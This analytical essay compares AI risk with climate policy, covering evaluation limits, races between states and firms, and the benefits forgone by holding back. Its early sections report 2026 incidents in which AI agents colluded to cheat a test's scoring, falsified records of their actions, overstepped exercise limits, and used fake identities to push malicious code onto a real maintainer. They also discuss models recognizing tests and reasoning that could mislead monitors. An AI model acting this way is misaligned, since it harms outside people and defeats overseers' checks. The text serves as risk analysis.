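More tests help only if they can catch what earlier tests missed. A 50% pass rate among dangerous systems could mean that each system has an even chance of passing each test, or that half of them recognize every test of this kind and pass, while the other half recognize none and fail. In the second case, once a system has passed one test, nine more passes add no information.

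| Chance that a dangerous system passes | After one pass | After ten independent passes | After ten passes, if the same systems always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.01% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 9.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to a record without incidents. Such a record is reassuring only if a dangerous system would probably have caused an incident that people noticed. A dangerous system might have caused none because it lacked the ability or opportunity, or because it detected that people were watching.

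People may also miss an incident that did happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. It discovered the fourth only in August, seven months after it happened, because the search had left out a set of transcripts.

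### The incidents of July 2026

Two larger incidents in July 2026 involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

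The agents behaved much like Brown and Cox's attackers, who act on what they think the defender will do. The agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and many worked on ways around that check, including ways to falsify the records of their own actions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified material, all of it small in scale. METR's figures are approximate because it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyze the transcripts.

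The other incident happened at AISI. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organizations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

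Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), but this is not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, and some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task, so the incident is evidence of misaligned action but not of a lasting hostile aim.

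Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case for AISI in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Testing a model only by asking it what would be wrong to do could therefore miss this danger.

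Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

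In the Bayesian example, a system that attacks 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did, passes a single scenario 40% of the time, so a pass lowers a 10% estimate to 4.3%. If a system with the same tendency recognized 95% of tests and held back whenever it did, it would pass 97% of the time, and a pass would lower the estimate only to 9.7%.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of samples, but in 89% its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave differently if it treated the targets as real. A low score can be misleading for another reason. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but when it gave up, the main reasons were practical obstacles, not that the attack was wrong. A more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome those obstacles.

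### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of July, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the previous rating was "very low". Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

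In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

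Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

The low estimate depends on the models' limited capabilities, so it may not hold for more capable models released later. METR had access to much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

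### Opposition to climate policy

People also resist climate policy strategically. Companies lobby against carbon taxes, factories can move to countries without them, and owners of oil and coal may sell faster if they expect strict limits later. Machines other than AI systems can also detect when they are being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that reduced pollution during official emissions tests.

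A climate planner can't treat the effect of a carbon tax on emissions as fixed, because opponents of the tax can change how much carbon dioxide people emit. But they can't change how the gas behaves in the air, and its warming effect doesn't weaken while scientists are measuring it.

### Inspecting AI systems and improving defenses

AI systems are easier to study than terrorists in some ways. Järviniemi and colleagues could rerun an AI model from the moment before an attack with one fact changed, and read its written reasoning. After its incomplete search, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. A developer can also retrain a model or replace it with a safer one.

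Each of these methods has weaknesses. Retraining a model until it passes a test may make it safer, or only better at recognizing the test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning could mislead a monitor, and report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company for this reason. A developer can replace only the models it still controls, not those whose weights have been published.

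Defenders adapt as well. After the July incident, AISI began building tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code used no special tools and was simply reviewing changes from strangers, as maintainers ordinarily do. AISI warns that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

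Brown and Cox recommend spending less effort on guessing where terrorists will strike and more on strengthening infrastructure to withstand an attack. AISI takes the same approach to its tests, which it says must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack an outside project, even if it passed every earlier test because it recognized that it was being tested. But most of the value of AI agents comes from letting them act on real systems, so isolating them outside the laboratory means giving up some of that value.

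## Free riding and racing: incentives between countries

A developer pays to isolate its AI agents, but much of the protection goes to other people. Countries have a similar problem with carbon emissions, because each pays for its own cuts and everyone benefits. A country that holds back on AI may also fall behind a rival. Neither problem arises in Pindyck's analysis, because it assumes a single planner.

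### The climate game

Suppose two equal halves of the world make Pindyck's early abatement decision separately. None of the early carbon dissipates, abatement costs 6% of GDP, and both halves will abate later if the bad state occurs. If one half abates early, the atmosphere in the bad state contains 8 units of carbon dioxide instead of 12, and by Pindyck's formula the expected loss falls by 3.6% of GDP in both halves. If both abate early, the atmosphere contains 4 units and the expected loss falls by 7.9% of GDP. The table shows one half's net gain, as a share of its own GDP, compared with no early abatement anywhere.

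| This half's choice | Other half abates | Other half does not |
|---|---|---|
| Abate | +1.9% | −2.4% |
| Do not abate | +3.6% | 0 |

Each half does better by not abating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both abated than if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A half that benefits from the other's abatement without abating itself is free riding.

If only half the world abates, the world as a whole still benefits, since the abatement costs 3% of world GDP and gains about 3.6%. But the half that abates pays the whole cost and gets only half of the benefit. Smaller countries have even less reason to act. A country with a tenth of the world's economy and emissions would pay 6% of its GDP and get back 0.7%. A country would need about 80% of the world economy to gain from abating alone.

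### The AI game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A state that pauses may still finish first, but is less likely to if its rival races. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states equally.

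A safe win is worth 1, and in the most competitive version of the model, a safe loss is worth 0. Each state loses an amount *C* if control is lost. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states, using the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty plotted in the paper.

| This state | Rival | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
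| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 |

If losing control is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the climate game. If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state should pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. If *C* is above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races.

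Fear of the other side matters more in the AI game. When *C* is 1, a state gains 0.07 by racing if its rival pauses and 0.22 if its rival races, about three times as much. In the climate game, one half gains 1.7% of GDP by refusing to abate if the other half abates and 2.4% if it doesn't.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma more directly, by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone then always becomes less secure. But this measure leaves out the loss that both countries suffer if either loses control, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that loss can make pausing worthwhile.

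### Total effort and the weakest participant

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global public goods by whose efforts determine the result. For climate change, the result depends on countries' combined efforts, and a ton of carbon dioxide avoided in Brazil helps as much as a ton avoided in Norway. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the virus could spread again from any country that still had it. For a third type, such as deflecting an asteroid, one country's success is enough.

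AI risk can resemble either climate change or smallpox. If four developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If two of them hold back, it falls to 9.8%. But if the danger comes only from the first developer to pass a capability threshold, perhaps because its system would either take control or help prevent later disasters, the risk stays at 5% until all four hold back. The table compares these cases with early abatement by each quarter of Pindyck's world.

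| Number holding back, out of four | Climate: expected later loss | AI: separate risks | AI: first past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% of GDP | 18.5% | 5% |
| One | 14.5% | 14.3% | 5% |
| Two | 12.7% | 9.8% | 5% |
| Three | 10.6% | 5% | 5% |
| Four | 8.4% | 0% | 0% |

When each developer poses a separate risk, restraint by half of them achieves 47% of what restraint by all would achieve, compared with 45% for carbon. In the threshold case, partial restraint changes only who reaches the threshold first and when, and it can do harm. If the leader holds back and the next developer is less careful, with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the leader's restraint doubles the risk and delays the danger, probably by only a few months.

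Which case applies depends on the danger. One company's agents can break out of a test and cause an accident whatever other companies do, so each company that takes more care lowers the total risk. Misuse of open-weight models is closer to the threshold case, because attackers can use the best model anyone has released. A flaw in methods shared by all four developers would also make their risks less independent, so restraint by two of them would achieve less than the table suggests.

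Roussel and colleagues' model lies between the two cases. If one of two equal states pauses, the chance of losing control falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the other state keeps racing and now wins 82% of the time. A pause by one state therefore achieves 18% of the risk reduction that a pause by both would.

A developer may also be the weakest participant by mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If each goes ahead once it judges the risk acceptable, the most optimistic developer goes first, and its estimate may be the least accurate.

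### What happens when rivals know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), the best-known model of an AI race, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

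A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" toward the others. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table applies the model's formulas with *µ* = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
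|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, and so, less obviously, does more information. If two teams don't know how strong either of them is, each has an even chance of winning, and cutting corners could turn a win it might have had anyway into a disaster. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners. When each team knows both teams' strength, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, so it takes few precautions when the race is close.

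Revealing capabilities can make a race safer as well as more dangerous. At low capability and low enmity, the version in which teams know one another's capabilities can be safer than the one in which each team knows only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have more reason to cut corners when they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning.

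Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses its safety level once, so nobody can respond if a rival cuts corners. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies adjust their speed continuously. A safety threshold rises as research on controlling AI progresses. The risk of a disaster, which would end both companies' profits, depends on how far the more advanced company is above the threshold. A company that races alone therefore creates the same risk as two racing together.

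Fudenberg and Koh convert the changing risk of a race into an equivalent constant rate of disaster. Suppose *α* is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. If the disaster rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a slow pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because at least one company would gain by changing its strategy. Between the two cutoffs, either a slow pace or a race can last.

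In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The equivalent disaster rate is 0.9. Two companies that start level are each worth 0.40 if they keep to the speed of safety research and 0.345 if they race. But if a company with a small lead slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing, it is worth only 0.340. Both companies would prefer a slow pace, but neither can achieve it alone.

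Secrecy makes such restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide new models for a time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favor openness about internal models, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' results often favor ignorance. These conclusions are compatible because knowing that a rival is close may make a company hurry, while knowing that the rival is keeping its promises may let it slow down. Inspectors could confirm that a company is following agreed safety rules without telling its rivals how capable its models are.

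In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race by having pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but increased the participant's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

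Participants chose unsafe development about as often at 90% as at 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. A rival's unsafe choice in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development, and participants who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these last two patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. Participants also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is better evidence about the pressure to keep up than about how governments would treat a danger to everyone.

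### Waiting alone

Competition also changes the argument for keeping options open. In the valley example, building the dam now is worth 12 and waiting for information is worth 13. This assumes that nobody else can build on the site. If there is a chance *q* that a rival builds first and takes all the earnings, waiting is worth only

13 × (1 − *q*),

which is less than 12 once *q* exceeds 1 in 13, or about 8%. If the rival's dam also brought the waiting planner benefits worth 5, the limit would rise to 12.5%.

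If only one country delays building superintelligence, it can still decide later whether to build it. But it cannot ensure that a world without superintelligence remains possible, and a rival's system may cause the harm it was waiting to learn about before it decides. Quasi-option value therefore supports waiting alone only if other countries are unlikely to build superintelligence, or if the country has a large enough lead to wait without being overtaken.

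Waiting alone works better for harms that stay within a country's borders. If a country keeps language models out of its schools, its pupils avoid whatever harm the models do to learning, even if every other country allows them.

### Reasons for states to cooperate

States may have a stronger common interest in controlling AI than in cutting emissions. A country that burns more coal suffers only part of the damage, and some cold countries may even gain from moderate warming. But a country that loses control of a superintelligent system is likely to be among the victims. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this shared risk makes a joint pause stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6, even if each state cares only about itself.

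The threshold falls if the prize for winning is smaller or the outcome of the race is less certain. If a safe loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, a joint pause is stable when *C* is above 0.8. Doubling the technological uncertainty in the original case has almost the same effect.

Policy depends on how large governments *believe* *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England and the AI safety institutes that followed. But their examples of government action mostly date from 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's executive order on AI safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation partly for fear of losing ground to competitors. It argues that the same fear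 could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research.

An agreement on AI is also easier because few countries matter. By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China have received 82% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, but they emit less than half of the world's carbon dioxide. The chips for training leading models come from a few suppliers and run in large data centers, so inspectors could count the chips and check how their owners use them.

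However, inspectors might miss training spread over several smaller sites, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. Inspectors would also need to see what developers do inside their data centers, which states may regard as a military secret. Roussel and colleagues accept that a lack of ways to verify an agreement could prevent a moratorium even if it were in both states' interests.

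A leading country could also give its rival a reason to hold back. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model of competition between states, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, because either side loses the benefits by breaking it. But if the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes.

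*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models international races, suggests that the country behind sometimes waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. It does so if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. A larger lead, which chip controls might help to maintain, could therefore make a race safer. But if the controls also made the rivals more hostile, the country behind could have less reason to wait.

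### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

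His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort.

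This is evidence that the leading companies see a common interest in slowing down, but public support requires little of them. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone, which makes cheating easier to detect but does not itself slow development. He also presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up companies' commercial advantage or the American lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up before both settle at the slower pace. A company or country in second place has less reason to accept an agreement that keeps it there.

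In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Amodei's concern may be genuine, but an agreement among the leading companies could also protect their profits.

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions soon raised a similar objection in court. On September 18, they sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies broke antitrust law, mostly on September 12, when Amodei published the essay and the other leaders publicly agreed with it. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to progress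 more slowly than competition would require.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety discussions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lawyer argues that private agreements between the most powerful companies themselves endanger safety.

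Antitrust law could matter most when both pacing and racing are possible equilibria. In that case, each company would slow down if it expected the others to, but it needs a reason to expect that. The obvious way to get one is to talk to the others, which the lawsuit makes legally riskier. A government rule that applied to every company would create the same expectation without a private agreement.

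The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding. Audits could help companies trust one another, but passing them doesn't limit how fast a company can develop AI.

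In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how far AI can speed up its own development. He also reports that outside evaluators have started work at Anthropic. But he rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that careful developers could make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this last claim without arguing for it. The disagreement affects the case for restraint, because racing is much more attractive to a developer who expects to do it safely.

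Cooperation between the United States and China has gone less far. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, while urging the United States to keep its chip export controls. A hotline could help contain an accident and might build some trust, but it does not require either country to slow down.

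## The cost of holding back: abatement spending and forgone AI benefits

Even if countries could trust one another to hold back on AI, they would still have to decide whether restraint is worth what they would give up. In climate policy, restraint mostly means paying for new equipment, whose price has been falling. In AI policy, it means forgoing whatever the technology would have delivered in the meantime, possibly including cures for most diseases. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each calculated how much danger such benefits would justify. Their answers range from about 2% to 97%, depending on the assumptions.

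### What abatement costs now

In 2014, Fisher and Le compared their estimate of 1% to 2% of world GDP to an insurance premium. Recent estimates for Britain are lower. The Climate Change Committee, which advises the UK government, calculated in 2020 that reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would cost £478 billion, less than 1% of GDP over thirty years. According to Evans (2026), in *Factcheck*, the committee lowered its estimate in 2025 to £108 billion, less than 0.2% of GDP, largely because electric vehicles had become cheaper. The new figure, about £4 billion a year, leaves out money already spent because the committee measures it against a baseline in which Britain makes no further emissions cuts.

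The £108 billion net cost is £670 billion of extra investment minus £562 billion of savings on running costs. Nobody can recover the investment, which comes to roughly 1% of GDP. The savings arrive later and depend partly on the price of oil and gas. If the savings were a fifth lower than expected, the net cost would double.

Carbon Brief's *CCC: Net-zero will protect UK from fossil-fuel price shocks* reports that the Climate Change Committee published its first full cost-benefit analysis of the UK's net-zero target in 2026. The committee estimated that the benefits, including cleaner air and avoided climate damage, would average £110 billion a year. Poorer countries that rely on coal and pay more to borrow may face higher costs than Britain, but Britain's investment, even measured gross, is far below the 6% of GDP in Pindyck's example.

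### The break-even probability

Suppose restraint costs *C* whatever happens, and prevents a loss of *D* if the bad outcome would otherwise have occurred. Restraint is then worthwhile if the probability of the bad outcome is higher than

*C* / *D*.

In Pindyck's example with no dissipation, early abatement costs 6% of GDP and reduces the loss in the bad state by 15.8%. The break-even probability is therefore 6/15.8, or 38%, which is below the 50% that Pindyck assumes. If abatement cost 2%, the break-even probability would be 13%.

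AI restraint might cost much more than that and still have a similar break-even probability. If it costs 20% of output and prevents a loss of 50%, the break-even probability is 40%. Large forgone benefits therefore do not by themselves determine whether restraint is worthwhile, because the break-even probability also depends on the size of the loss prevented.

The benefit forgone through restraint and the loss from disaster must both be measured from the outcome if AI goes well. Suppose output is 100 today, and AI would raise it to 120 if it went well and cut it to 50 if it went badly. Restraint forgoes 20 and disaster loses 70, so restraint and going ahead have the same expected output when the probability of disaster is 29%. If success would raise output to 1,000 instead, restraint forgoes 900 and disaster loses 950, and the break-even probability is 95%. Very large benefits can therefore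 justify very large risks, provided that each extra unit of output is worth as much as the last.

The calculation also assumes that restraint prevents every disaster. In the 40% example, if restraint prevents only half of them, the break-even probability doubles to 80%. If it prevents fewer than 40%, restraint is never worthwhile. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two equal states, a pause by one state removed only 18% of the risk.

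### How large are the forgone benefits?

Some economists take the most optimistic forecasts seriously and consider growth of about 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years. At that rate, delaying AI by one year would leave output about 7% lower for as long as the fast growth lasted. This is several times Fisher and Le's estimate for abatement. But if AI raised growth only to 2.6%, the slower of Acemoglu and Lensman's two cases, a year's delay would lower output by about 0.6%, less than Fisher and Le's figure. Forgone AI benefits are therefore far larger than abatement costs only if AI greatly accelerates growth.

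Measured gains are much smaller than the optimistic forecasts. Jones (2025) put the productivity improvement in software at 25% in an October 2025 talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If software work made up 4% of the economy, a 25% gain would raise total output by 1%, once. Growth of 10% a year would require eight times that increase every year, on top of normal growth. AI models have become much better at programming since the talk, so the 25% figure is probably out of date.

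Jones argues that even very capable AI might raise output slowly, because most products require a series of tasks and the slowest ones limit the total. For example, a new program might take ten weeks, with four spent writing code and six spent deciding what to build, testing it and selling it. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, the program would still take six weeks, so output would rise by at most two thirds unless AI also sped up the other tasks.

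History partly supports this caution. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet automated much work, but American economic growth stayed near 2% a year. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could do the same. In that case, giving up AI would still be costly, because growth would fall below 2%. He nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more over thirty years than the internet did.

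### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the first version of his model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption, so the risk is worth taking. As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

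How soon they reach that point depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), they should use AI for 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. With a coefficient of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should stop immediately in both cases, because the expected loss is already 12% of consumption.

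In the second version, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the entire risk of extinction occurs immediately. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting in three cases: AI raises growth to 10%, AI brings unlimited wealth immediately, or AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average.

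| Relative risk aversion | Faster growth | Unlimited wealth | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, a year of life in Jones's model is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. A year is worth 6 now and would be worth at most 7, even with unlimited wealth. The discounted total for all future years is 325 without AI and 342 with the faster growth from AI. Holding back would give up 17 and extinction would lose all 342, so the break-even probability of extinction is 17/342, or 4.9%. Unlimited wealth would raise the total only to 350, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of the same benefit.

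Longer lives have a much larger effect because people value extra years of life more than extra consumption. If AI also halves mortality, the total rises to 458. Restraint then means forgoing 133, and the break-even probability is 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because dying of cancer and dying in an AI disaster are equally bad to a person who cares only about staying alive.

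In the October talk, Jones summarizes these results as a tolerable risk of 33% with log utility, 2% or less with greater risk aversion, and 25% if AI also halves mortality. The 33% comes from the first version, where the risk builds up over 40 years. The "2% or less" is too low for a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 in the second version. At a coefficient of 5, the top of Pindyck's range, the formulas give 0.6% if AI only speeds up growth and 25% if it also halves mortality. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that when risk aversion is above 1, a planner should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI accelerates growth.

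In these results, the case for taking large risks depends on medicine. The median AI researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster. With a coefficient of 2, faster growth alone could justify a risk of about 5% at most, but 5% is far below 29%.

In Jones's model, society can only adopt AI now or never adopt it. He notes that waiting may be best if the risk can be reduced. In an online post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden extended the model to allow pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he reported that a pause is best in some cases.

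### Bostrom's life-expectancy model

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing aging.

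In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it now is better than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even probability is 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people live for another 60 instead of 40, it is 20/60, or 33%.

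The 97% depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as a year today. Bostrom also considers a discount rate of 3%, which is within the range climate economists use. At that rate, his formulas make the 1,400 years worth about 33 years today and the 40 years worth about 18. The break-even probability then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the break-even probability rises to 72%.

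Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore also considers people who value each additional year less than the one before. For them, the best delay is somewhat longer, but the general pattern is the same.

### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's timing model allows safety research to reduce the risk before launch. Each year of waiting makes superintelligence safer, but some people die before they can benefit. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk at launch by more than the chance of dying of something else in that year, roughly speaking. More exactly, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk falls to

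(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (0.07%) and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table applies the formula without discounting. It shows the best delay in years for different starting risks and speeds of safety progress.

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
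|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
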